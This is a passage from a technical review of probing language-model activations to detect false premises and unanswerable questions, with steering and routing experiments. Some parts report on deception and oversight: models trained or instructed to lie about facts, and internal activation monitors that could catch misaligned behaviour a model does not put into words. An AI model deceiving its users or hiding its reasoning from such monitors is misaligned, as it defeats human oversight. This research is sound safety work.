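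Resetting the direction's threshold is useful if someone has labelled questions from the new setting, but the researchers used 800 for each reset. The comparison is also uneven because they didn't adjust the classifier's threshold, which might have helped it transfer better too.

Lavi and colleagues examined 100 questions that the direction had misclassified and judged that 26 had the wrong label. For example, the dataset listed "Where is the ileum located in the body?" as unanswerable, although the passage described the ileum as the final part of the small intestine.

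### How well the direction transfers to false premises

Lavi and colleagues also applied their directions to questions without a passage. After they reset the thresholds, F1 was 71.3–78.7 on SelfAware but only 59.1–61.9 on CREPE's false presuppositions. With the original thresholds, F1 on CREPE was 35.6–46.0.

The weaker result on CREPE makes sense because the direction was trained to distinguish passages that contain an answer from passages that don't. Recognising that power plants don't store current requires comparing the question with knowledge about the world, which the model may lack for some of CREPE's false premises. The two problems may share some internal signal, but a detector for missing answers is a poor substitute for one trained on false premises.

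Directions learned from impossible maths and coding problems give results that are just as uneven. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* applied them to FalseQA, a benchmark of false-premise questions, and found AUROCs from 0.59, not far above guessing, to 0.90. For a probe trained on CREPE itself, the simpler difference-of-means method seems to work better than logistic regression, which it beat in all five models in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*.

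### Steering a model to abstain

Since Lavi and colleagues chose their directions for their effect on one token, they checked whether full replies changed too. They added the direction at strengths from −2 to 2 and used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each reply was an abstention. These are the averages across the datasets:

| Steering strength | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
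|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

The direction clearly affects whether the model abstains. Its success at strength 2 is partly due to the selection process, which favoured directions that make the model say "unanswerable". The drop at −2 is more informative because the process did not select for it.

But steering at full strength did not make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. At strength 2, the model refused nearly everything, including 95.2% of the questions it should have answered. The same approach, applied to false premises, could make a model contest almost every question. To be useful, an intervention would have to depend on the probe's score, so that it acts only on questions the probe flags.

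### A large gap that needs controls

An informal experiment from 2026 found an even larger gap between a probe's detection ability and the model's behavior. A logistic-regression probe on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B classified SelfAware's questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions. The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions. On average, the probe gave slightly higher scores for unanswerability to the unanswerable questions the model tried to answer than to those on which it abstained.

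Llama abstained on 27.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more often than on the unanswerable ones. Its abstentions may therefore have depended on whether it could recall a particular fact, which the probe was not trained to detect. Some may also be labelling errors, since a model with 3 billion parameters judged the replies and a person checked only 15 of them. These results are not enough to conclude that Llama detects which questions have no answer and responds anyway.

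SelfAware makes the gap hard to interpret. A model that speculates about transport in 2050 hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and much of the probe's accuracy may come from telltale words in the benchmark.

### A probe trained on false premises

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* describes a more direct test, which trained a logistic-regression probe on Minerva-7B's activations for the paper's 640 matched prompts. The true and false versions of each prompt differed only in the name they asserted, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the presence of an assertion or the style of a question.

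At layer 10, the probe classified 77% of prompts correctly on facts it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. Across layers 19 to 29, its accuracy was about 61%. This is far below 97.4%, probably in part because the matched prompts remove many of the cues that SelfAware leaves in. The two results also come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable.

On a separate benchmark, the layer-10 probe detected the falsehood in 18 of the 29 prompts that Minerva answered wrongly, and it raised false alarms on 4 of 20 prompts with true premises. These samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is wide, from 44% to 77%.

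In a further experiment, removing the probe's direction from Minerva's activations restored the correct answer in none of 25 cases. Removing the direction associated with the false name, such as the name of the wrong painter, restored it in 11. The paper concludes that the probe reads a real signal that does not control the reply.

The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It removed the direction only in layers 19 to 29, well after the layer where the probe worked best. More importantly, if the direction represents that a premise is false, removing it should make the model less likely to object. A better test would be to strengthen the signal and see whether the model objects to more false premises without also objecting to true ones.

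## Checking what the probe has learned

A probe can score well by detecting something that usually accompanies false premises instead of the false premises themselves. The matched prompts for Minerva-7B limit this risk, but real user questions differ in many ways. Researchers therefore compare a probe's score with what simpler explanations would predict, using a separate test for each explanation.

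| What the probe may be detecting | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Telltale words | Train a classifier on the question's words alone |
| Topic or genre | Take both kinds of question from one source, then try the probe on a set built in another way |
| Unfamiliar names | Compare questions about equally well-known people and things |
| General uncertainty | Measure the model's confidence, and see whether the probe also flags sound questions that the model gets wrong |
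| Something the model would report if asked | Ask it whether the premise is false, and score its replies on the same scale |

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests reading every probe score against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best score that simple inputs, such as the wording, allow. The ceiling is the best score that all the available information allows. What matters is how much of the gap between them the probe recovers:

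share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg mainly uses R², the share of variation that a prediction explains, but the same calculation can be roughly applied to AUROC. With a ceiling of 1, a probe that scores 0.8 closes half the gap between floor and ceiling if the floor is 0.6, and none of it if the floor is 0.8. Garg re-examined four influential claims about what language models represent, including truth and users' demographics. Some held up against a floor computed from the text alone, but the text largely explained others.

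### Where the near-perfect score on SelfAware comes from

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* applies most of these tests to five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. On SelfAware, its probes reached an AUROC of 0.97–0.99. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a question but ignores their order, reached 0.87 without access to the models.

The probes still did better than the word counts, ranking 2% of pairs the wrong way round (a score of 0.98) compared with 13% (0.87). But a bag of words is a weak baseline, because it misses anything that depends on word order or on recognising that different words belong to the same topic. Comparing the probes with a separate text encoder would be a stricter test. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) re-examined probes for malicious requests and found the same problem. Simple classifiers based on short word sequences performed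 comparably, and the probes relied on trigger words and instructional patterns.

On SelfAware, the probe is less likely to be detecting general uncertainty. If it were detecting that the model was about to make a mistake, it should also flag answerable questions that the model answers wrongly. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tested this by training a probe only on unanswerable questions and on answerable ones that the model got right. The probe then grouped the wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones, separating them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. Each of the five models had only 36 to 54 wrongly answered questions, but the result was similar in all of them.

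The possibility that the probe is detecting unfamiliar names is harder to rule out. In Gemma 2 2B, a probe trained on SelfAware scored 0.76 on a set that pairs questions about invented countries with the same questions about real ones. These questions share no vocabulary with SelfAware's philosophical ones, so the probe had learned more than a word list. However, the invented countries also have unfamiliar names, and the model's ordinary answer confidence scored higher on this set, at 0.90.

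A stricter test used real countries, including some whose capitals the model didn't reliably know. In a subset of 30 question groups where a country's prominence no longer predicted the label, a detector built from Gemma's internal features still scored 0.96. However, that detector identified facts the model lacked rather than false premises. The matched Einstein questions already control for unfamiliar names, since both mention the same person and prize.

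### What remains on real false premises

CREPE's questions all come from the same Reddit forum, which removes most differences in genre. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* used 500 sound questions and 500 with false presuppositions, and tested the probes on half of them. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Signal | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 0.87 | 0.59 |
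| Classifier trained on answer confidence | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Asking the model if it can answer correctly | 0.59–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model if its answer was right | 0.62–0.78 | 0.54–0.58 |
| Asking the model if the premise is false | Not reported | 0.43–0.67 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference-of-means probe | Not reported | 0.74–0.78 |
| Logistic-regression probe trained on SelfAware | – | 0.65–0.70 |

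Both the probes and the word-count baseline did much worse on CREPE than on SelfAware. In every model, both kinds of probe beat the word counts, the model's confidence and all three ways of asking the model. The difference-of-means probe beat the best way of asking by 0.08 to 0.17, and the logistic regression probe beat it by only 0.04 to 0.10. With about 250 test questions of each kind, each score is uncertain by roughly 0.05 either way, so the advantage over asking is more convincing for the difference-of-means probe.

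A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 covers about 40% of the range between the floor of 0.59 and the ceiling of 1. The true ceiling is probably lower because annotators disagreed about some of CREPE's labels, so the probe may be doing better than 40% suggests.

For the same reason, the drop from SelfAware to CREPE doesn't show how much less the models represent about false premises. In one of Garg's experiments, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the gap as before.

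A probe trained on SelfAware, which has no false-premise category, ranked CREPE questions almost as well as a logistic-regression probe trained on CREPE itself. Both probes may therefore mostly detect a general sign that a question has no straightforward answer, rather than false premises specifically. Lavi and colleagues also found weak but better-than-chance transfer from missing answers to CREPE, which fits this reading. It would be worth training a bag-of-words classifier on SelfAware and testing it on CREPE to see how much of the transfer comes from vocabulary.

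Words, genre and answer confidence, three of the explanations in the first table, probably don't account for the probe's whole score on CREPE. Unfamiliar topics are harder to rule out. CREPE also doesn't test what the model knows, so some of the probe's errors may come from gaps in the model's knowledge, which no probe could fix.

### When asking the model works as well

A model's output scores can contain information that is missing from its reply. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), small models judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of statements. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half were valid conclusions made invalid by a single edit. Qwen3-0.6B answered "YES" every time, so its replies did not distinguish the two groups, but a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.964.

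Most of the information the probe detected was also available without it. The model scores "YES" and "NO" before answering, and the difference between these scores separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. "YES" always scored higher, but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger difference before counting the answer as "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's advantage in AUROC over the score difference shrank to 0.008.

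A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap on CREPE. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* asked the models whether each question rested on a false or mistaken premise, and used the probability of "no" rather than the word the model chose. AUROC depends only on how this probability ranks the questions, so moving the cut-off would not change it. However, the paper tried only one prompt wording and gave the models no worked examples. In a harder task from Villuri and colleagues, which required following two or three moves on a grid, the smallest model's probe led by 0.118, similar to the gap on CREPE. A probe may have more to add when a model has only partly worked out the answer.

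Villuri and colleagues also measured how much of the probe's score came from the conclusion's plausibility. When they removed the statements the conclusion was supposed to follow from, the AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.817, so a large part of the signal didn't depend on any logical check. The drop was larger, from 0.915 to 0.592, for grammatical conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom.

A similar test would suit false-premise probes. If a probe still flags "Albert Einstein was awarded the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics for what reason?" after the name is removed, it can't be detecting the mismatch between Einstein and 1920.

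### Errors that resemble real knowledge

Even a probe that passes these tests may be detecting how strongly the model recalls a fact rather than whether the fact is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston, it may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" just because Portland is a city. But if it completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago", it is using a real link between Obama and Chicago, even though he wasn't born there.

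To tell these cases apart, the researchers blocked attention from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predicted next words changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The researchers then trained separate probes to distinguish each kind from correct answers.

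| AUROC against correct answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unassociated errors, probes | 0.91–0.93 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Unassociated errors, answer probability | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Associated errors, probes | 0.58–0.69 | 0.57–0.63 |
| Associated errors, answer probability | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The probes reliably detected errors that had little basis, but had trouble with errors based on real associations. This is partly because the researchers sorted the errors by attention from the subject, which one of the probes also takes as input. But a probe on the last token's activations, which doesn't use attention directly, showed the same pattern.

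Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. Llama refused 82% of new cases when trained and tested on unassociated errors, but only 33% when trained and tested on associated errors. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, making up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views and 1% of answers about those with the fewest.

This may make near-miss premises hard to detect, though that is an inference, because Cheang and colleagues studied models' own errors, not errors in users' questions. Einstein is a very well-known subject with strong links to physics and the Nobel Prize, so a question that mentions the 1920 prize should trigger much of the same recall as one that mentions the 1921 prize. If the activations mostly reflect the strength of that recall, a probe would have trouble telling these two questions apart, but would more easily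 flag a question about Einstein's prize for ballet.

There are also reasons to expect a better result. A model that has stored the right year has something to compare 1920 with, while a model that has stored Chicago as Obama's birthplace may not. The Minerva probe's 77% accuracy on matched prompts also suggests that a probe can detect at least some substitutions. Reporting a probe's score separately for near and distant falsehoods would test this. Zhu and colleagues' questions would be a good starting point because they vary how closely the false object resembles the true one.

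### Moving from templates to realistic statements

Many early probes learned from crude falsehoods such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, tested whether these probes work on more realistic errors. They repeated Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 experiment, which trained small neural networks on the activations of Llama-2-7B and OPT-6.7B as the models processed true and false template sentences. They then made the test harder in two steps.

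The researchers first replaced random falsehoods with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the truth. They also dropped facts whose true version the model assigned a low probability. Next, they replaced the templates with the models' own answers to questions from TriviaQA. They asked each question ten times, used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly about half the time.

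| Average accuracy | Llama-2-7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original template sentences, best layer | 83% | 71% |
| Plausible template falsehoods, best layer | 77% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers, range across layers | 56–59% | 56–58% |

Plausible falsehoods lowered accuracy by only about six points, so the probes weren't just recognising absurd sentences. Accuracy fell further on the models' own answers, where the probes did little better than guessing, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

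That last test may be unusually difficult because it selects facts about which the model answers inconsistently. A false-premise test that keeps only facts a model states correctly every time is likely to be easier. Still, 83% accuracy on templates poorly predicted how accurate the same kind of probe would be on realistic text, so a false-premise probe trained on the Movie or Prize questions would need a similar test. Good transfer between sets of simple statements does not settle what a probe detects either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that probes that transfer well may still track how coherent or likely a statement is.

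### How earlier text changes the reading

Test questions usually stand alone, but in a conversation a question follows other text, and that text can affect both the model's answers and a probe's score. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B completed simple factual sentences about which language someone speaks. The probability of the correct completion was 4.55 times lower when two false sentences came first than when true ones did.

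The researchers suggest that models learn to separate true from false statements because falsehoods tend to occur together in their training text. In a set of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. A model can therefore predict text better by keeping track of whether the text so far has been true. When the researchers trained small models on artificial data with this property, the models first memorised the facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false. If large models do something similar, a false premise might make them less likely to state true facts later in a reply. The experiment used openly false statements and didn't test this.

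Irrelevant context can also change a probe's score. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) put different sentences before a scientific claim. For example, a claim about when New York's days are shortest might follow a sentence saying that December is in winter there, or the same sentence with its letters replaced by random ones. In Llama-2-7B, for probes trained without context, the scrambled sentence moved the score about 0.7 to 1.0 times as much as the meaningful one. Training the probes with context lowered this ratio to about 0.4 to 0.6. If people will use a false-premise probe on questions that follow ordinary conversation, it should therefore be trained on such questions.

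The topic of the conversation also matters. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a simulated conversation can look non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The change mostly affected information about the conversation's topic, not generic facts. This complicates premise detection because a false premise is usually part of that topic.

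Instructions to lie change behaviour even more. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to be honest or dishonest before they labelled statements "True" or "False". For simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the dishonest one. Its internal features shifted most in the early and middle layers. Probes could still predict which label the model should give under either instruction.

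Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model keeps its information about the facts and switches the answer later. But they trained a separate set of probes for each instruction to predict the instructed label. Under the dishonest instruction, that label is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that predicts it could be reading either the truth or the planned answer.

A probe can give misleading results if the truth and the expected answer always match in its training data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained Gemma-2-9B to tell an ally whether a secret value was 0 or 1, and to tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. It ranked almost every pair backwards, which could look as if the model had hidden the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation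 scored 1.000 on the same activations. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the prompt stated the secret value outright, but the activations clearly still contained the truth.

A false-premise probe could be detecting that the model is about to object, rather than the falsehood itself. To separate the two, the probe's training set needs false premises that the model accepts and, ideally, some true premises that it wrongly disputes.

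A probe that detects several kinds of falsehood can still miss another kind. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B worked on the other four but failed to detect sycophantic falsehoods. A probe trained on every type together worked well on all of them. A probe for openly stated falsehoods may likewise need training on false premises to detect them.

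### Readable information and used information

The tests so far check only whether information is readable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations. They don't check whether the model uses that information, meaning that changing it changes the model's reply.

Maths problems provide a detailed example. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's written solution was wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, its AUROC was 0.95. When asked how confident it was, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as the 4.87 it gave its correct ones. The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models in four ways:

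- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's error direction while the model wrote. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and the strength.
- **Choosing among solutions.** They generated 12 solutions and picked the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B one, against 75% for both when they picked the most common answer.
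- **Retrying.** They asked the model to revise solutions that the probe flagged, which brought no gain. Even when they retried only solutions known to be wrong, accuracy rose by just one point.
- **Patching.** They replaced activations from a wrong solution with activations from a correct one. In the 3B model, accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two reduced it to zero.

Yuan, Su and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it can reveal an error but can't be used to correct it. The experiments support a weaker conclusion. Patching replaced everything in the activations, not just the error signal, so the resulting damage is weak evidence about that signal. In the 7B model, subtracting only the error direction in the same experiment raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the published 7B figures for this experiment are consistent with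 a sample of 15 problems. If that was the sample size, the gain was two problems and could easily be chance.

Using the probe to choose among solutions doesn't test causation, and the poor result may have another explanation. A probe can get a high AUROC across many problems partly by detecting which problems are hard, but that doesn't help it choose between two solutions to the same problem. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the error scores still differed, but only modestly. A false-premise probe could have the same weakness if it detects topics on which people are often mistaken, which is another reason to test it on matched questions.

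The evidence that models use what a probe reads is better for single facts. Ravfogel and colleagues added the difference between the average activations for true and false statements to layer 11 of Llama-3-8B, which tended to raise the probability of the correct completion, even after false sentences. Schouten and colleagues shifted Llama-2-13B's representation of a supporting statement towards "false". The probe's estimate that a conclusion drawn from that statement was true fell by up to about ten points. However, they measured this drop with the same probe direction they had used to make the shift, and did not check whether the model's answers changed.

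For false premises, the Minerva experiment did not establish whether models use the signal that these probes read. This matters a lot for steering, which can only work if the reply depends on the direction being changed. It matters less if a separate program uses the probe's score to choose how to handle the question, because the program can do this even if the model does not use the signal.

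## Using the probe's score to decide when to contest a premise

One way to use a probe's score is to tell the model to check the premise only when the score suggests that something is wrong. A simpler approach is to give that instruction with every question, without a probe. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* compared the two in a small pilot.

### Why an instruction to check premises is not enough

The pilot gave Llama-3.1-8B 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from CREPE, all of them new to the probe. The standard prompt asked for an answer in a few words. The premise-checking prompt also told the model to briefly point out any false assumption in the question instead of answering. A reply counted as contesting the premise only if it contained an explicit phrase of denial.

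With the standard prompt, Llama contested none of the false premises. With the premise-checking prompt, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. Some of its objections were false, such as the claim that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Qwen2.5-7B did worse, contesting 76% of false premises and 78% of sound questions.

The rise from 0% to 74% probably overstates the instruction's effect. The standard prompt asked for a few words and cut replies off at 24 tokens, which left little room for objections, while the premise-checking prompt allowed 48 tokens. But under each prompt, false-premise and sound questions had the same token limit, so comparing the two kinds of question is fair. With the instruction, both models objected much more often, but their objections were hardly better targeted at false premises. The pilot tried only one wording, and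 a larger model might follow the instruction more selectively.

### Routing questions by the probe's score

The alternative is to let a probe choose which questions get the premise-checking prompt. The probe in the pilot scores how likely a premise is to be sound, so a low score is a warning. Routing then takes three steps:

1. Run the question through the model and score its activations at the last prompt token.
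2. If the score is below a threshold, give the model the premise-checking prompt.
3. Otherwise, give it the standard prompt.

The threshold sent 35% of the questions to the premise-checking prompt. As a control, the pilot also sent a random 35% there, to measure how much of the result came from checking fewer questions.

| Questions given the premise-checking prompt | Llama: false premises contested | Llama: sound questions contested | Qwen: false premises contested | Qwen: sound questions contested |
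|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The probe clearly did better than chance. With probe routing, Llama contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions. To contest as many false premises with random routing, Llama would have to check about 57% of all questions, and it would then contest about 32% of the sound ones. But probe routing still left 58% of false premises uncontested, compared with 26% when Llama checked every question.

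Random routing is also an easy control to beat. The pilot did not include routing by the question's words alone or by the model's own yes-or-no judgement of the premise. Both signals were weaker than the probe on CREPE but better than chance for these two models, so either might have produced part of the gain without access to the activations.

### How many challenges would be correct

Half of the pilot's questions had false premises, but in CREPE's full test set only about a quarter do (751 of 3,004). This matters because sound questions then have more chances to cause false alarms. If π is the share of questions with false premises, T the share of those that the model contests, and F the share of sound questions that it contests, the precision (the share of challenges that are correct) is:

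precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If 250 of 1,000 questions have false premises and the other 750 are sound, Llama with probe routing would contest 0.42 × 250 = 105 false premises and 0.14 × 750 = 105 sound questions, so half of its challenges would be correct. If it checked every question instead, it would contest 0.74 × 250 = 185 false premises and 0.57 × 750 = 428 sound questions, so 30% of its challenges would be correct.

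| Per 1,000 questions | Correct challenges | Wrong challenges | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all checked | 185 | 428 | 30% |
| Llama, probe routing | 105 | 105 | 50% |
| Qwen, all checked | 190 | 585 | 25% |
| Qwen, probe routing | 103 | 120 | 46% |

Contesting questions at random would give a precision of 25%. With the instruction alone, Llama does only slightly better than this, and Qwen does no better. With routing, Llama makes 80 fewer correct challenges than when it checks everything, but also about 323 fewer wrong ones. Checking everything would be better only if missing a false premise did more than four times as much harm as disputing a sound question.

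These estimates are rough. With 120 questions of each kind, sampling error alone means Llama's 50% could be from about 38% to 62%. Precision would also be lower where false premises are rarer. At the 13% rate that Wang and colleagues found in real chatbot conversations, precision would be 31% with routing and 16% without.

The paper's claim that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision" can't be true of precision in the usual sense. In the pilot's balanced sample, Llama's precision rose from 74/(74 + 57) = 56% to 42/(42 + 14) = 75%, and tripling 56% would give more than 100%. With a quarter of premises false, precision rises by a factor of about 1.7. Even if false premises were extremely rare, the factor would only approach (42/14)/(74/57), or 2.3. The threefold figure does fit the results with routing in another way, because Llama contested false premises at three times the rate at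 which it contested sound questions. When it checked everything, it contested them at 1.3 times the rate.

### Whether the corrections are right

A model can rightly object to a premise and then correct it wrongly. To measure this, the pilot compared the replies with CREPE's corrections and annotated presuppositions using natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one text supports or contradicts another. When the models checked every question, Llama gave a validated correction for 47% of the false premises and Qwen for 61%.

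Llama's explicit challenges to false premises passed this check 53% of the time. Some of the rest were confident but wrong. Others may have been right but failed because their wording differed too much from the reference or the annotation was ambiguous, so the true share of correct challenges is probably higher.

The pilot gives no separate figure for the questions the probe selected. If the same 53% applied to them, about 56 of Llama's 210 challenges per 1,000 questions, or roughly one in four, would both target a false premise and correct it properly. With a better probe, the model would contest fewer sound questions, but it would still lack the facts it needs to correct some false premises.

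### What a guaranteed error limit costs

A more cautious system could decline to answer any question the probe flags. The threshold then determines what share of false-premise questions still gets an ordinary answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* tried to show with 95% confidence that this share was at most 15%.

The procedure uses four separate groups of questions: one to train the probe, one to choose the threshold, one to certify it and one for a final test. The certification group had 77 false-premise questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the probe missed 5 of these, or 6.5%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13.2%, but this upper bound is below the 15% limit, so the threshold passed. With Qwen2.5-14B, the probe missed 8, the upper bound was 18.0%, and the threshold failed. The thresholds for the other three models passed.

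On the final test, the four certified systems answered only 7–9% of false-premise questions, but they also answered only 9–25% of sound ones. If a quarter of 1,000 questions had false premises, the Llama system, which had the highest coverage, would answer about 188 sound questions and 19 with false premises. The share of answered questions with a false premise would fall from 25% to 9%, but the system would turn away about 562 sound questions.

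Whether a threshold passed also depended partly on how the data was randomly split. Across 100 random splits for each of four models, the threshold passed in only 45 to 55. Thresholds that passed exceeded the limit on the final test at most 4% of the time. The guarantee holds only for questions like those in the certification group, so a threshold certified on Reddit questions might not hold for medical ones.

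### Steering towards abstention instead

Routing changes only the prompt, whereas steering changes the model's activations. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, strong uniform steering made models refuse almost everything. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, tried to avoid this by making the steering strength depend on the input. They worked mainly with LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images.

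Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. To find useful features, they built 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. A quarter of the unanswerable questions contained false premises, such as an assumption that the image doesn't support. They chose three features that were more active when the model correctly selected "Unanswerable" and three that were more active when it correctly answered. Steering adds the first group's directions and subtracts the second's:

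h' = h + g × v

Here v is the combined steering vector and g is a gate between 0 and 1:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

The value u is the average activation of the abstention features at the last prompt token. The researchers set τ halfway between the average u for answerable training examples and the average for unanswerable ones, and T to a quarter of the distance between those averages. So (u − τ)/T is 2 and g is 0.88 at the average for unanswerable examples, while g is 0.12 at the average for answerable ones. The gate works much like the routing threshold, except that g never reaches zero.

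These are the results on UNK-VQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images:

| Method | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 37.5% | 33.2% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure of the evidence | 6.1% | 93.8% |
| Declining when the output is too uncertain (entropy) | 29.0% | 49.8% |
| Steering without the sparse autoencoder | 33.1% | 45.2% |
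| Dr. No | 31.5% | 50.3% |

As in the premise-checking pilot, the instruction alone was far too indiscriminate. Dr. No gained 17.1 points on unanswerable questions and lost 6.0 on answerable ones. The net effect again depends on the base rate, and overall accuracy rises only if more than 6.0/(6.0 + 17.1), or 26%, of questions are unanswerable. At 25%, overall accuracy would fall from 36.4% to 36.2%. Dr. No also did only slightly better than declining based on entropy, which needs no access to activations.

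On some other tasks, steering did less harm to accuracy on answerable questions. When Hasanov and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-2B on maths problems in text, the share of unanswerable problems it declined rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MM-UPD, a benchmark that pairs each solvable image question with an unsolvable version, the results depended on what was wrong with the question. When the question didn't fit the image, which is the case closest to a false premise, steering raised the share of pairs in which LLaVA handled both versions correctly from 53.4% to 57.6%. When the only problem was that the right option was missing, steering raised this share from 24.6% to 30.2%, but declining low-probability answers raised it to 41.3%.

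Routing and steering have not been tested on the same questions with the same model, so these figures don't show which is better at finding false premises. Routing has an advantage in correcting them because it prompts the model to name the error. Dr. No trains its steering on the choice of "Unanswerable", which wouldn't tell someone with the wrong year for Einstein's prize what the mistake was. Routing also leaves the model's replies to unflagged questions unchanged. But steering added only about 1% to running time in one small test, while routing has to process each flagged question a second time.

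### Internal monitors at AI companies

Google DeepMind already uses probes in public versions of Gemini, to detect misuse rather than false premises. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on requests for help with cyberattacks, in which the best systems use two thresholds. These systems treat a request as harmless if the probe's score is very low and as harmful if it is very high, and send the rest to a language model to judge. One such system used Gemini 2.5 Flash for only 8% of requests and made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini alone, although the margins of error were wide.

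This arrangement works because the second stage accurately judges the cases it receives. In the premise-checking pilot, the second stage was the same small model that disputed 57% of sound questions. Sending flagged questions to a stronger model, or to one that can look up the facts, might therefore help more than improving the probe, though the pilot didn't test this.

In the Gemini work, probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues reduced this problem by changing how the probe combines scores from different tokens, for example by taking the highest score instead of the average, so that a long harmless passage can't dilute the score of a short harmful one. The score of a false premise in the middle of a long message could be diluted in the same way.

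Anthropic has been developing a different kind of tool, which turns activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from those words. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. Anthropic used the method in safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. The descriptions sometimes included invented details, so researchers looked for recurring themes and tried to confirm them in other ways. In May 2026 the method also required too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

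Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers it increasingly urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The internal monitors would mainly be used to catch misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, not false premises.

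## Locating the attention heads that let a false premise mislead the model

A probe can flag a false premise without showing which parts of the model let the premise affect the answer. Yuan and colleagues looked for those parts in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. They measured how uncertain the models were, traced how the words of a question affect recall of the true fact, and then scored every attention head separately.

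### Uncertainty as a symptom

They expected a model to be less certain when it accepts a false premise, and compared three measures of uncertainty on the Movie questions. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, the measures are:

- U1 = −ℓ, for a single answer.
- U2, the average of U1 over several sampled answers.
- U3 = −(Σ_wrong ℓ + log Σ_correct e^ℓ) / (K + 1), where K is the number of wrong answers in the sample. This "semantic" measure pools the correct answers, because they all express the same fact, and counts each wrong answer separately.

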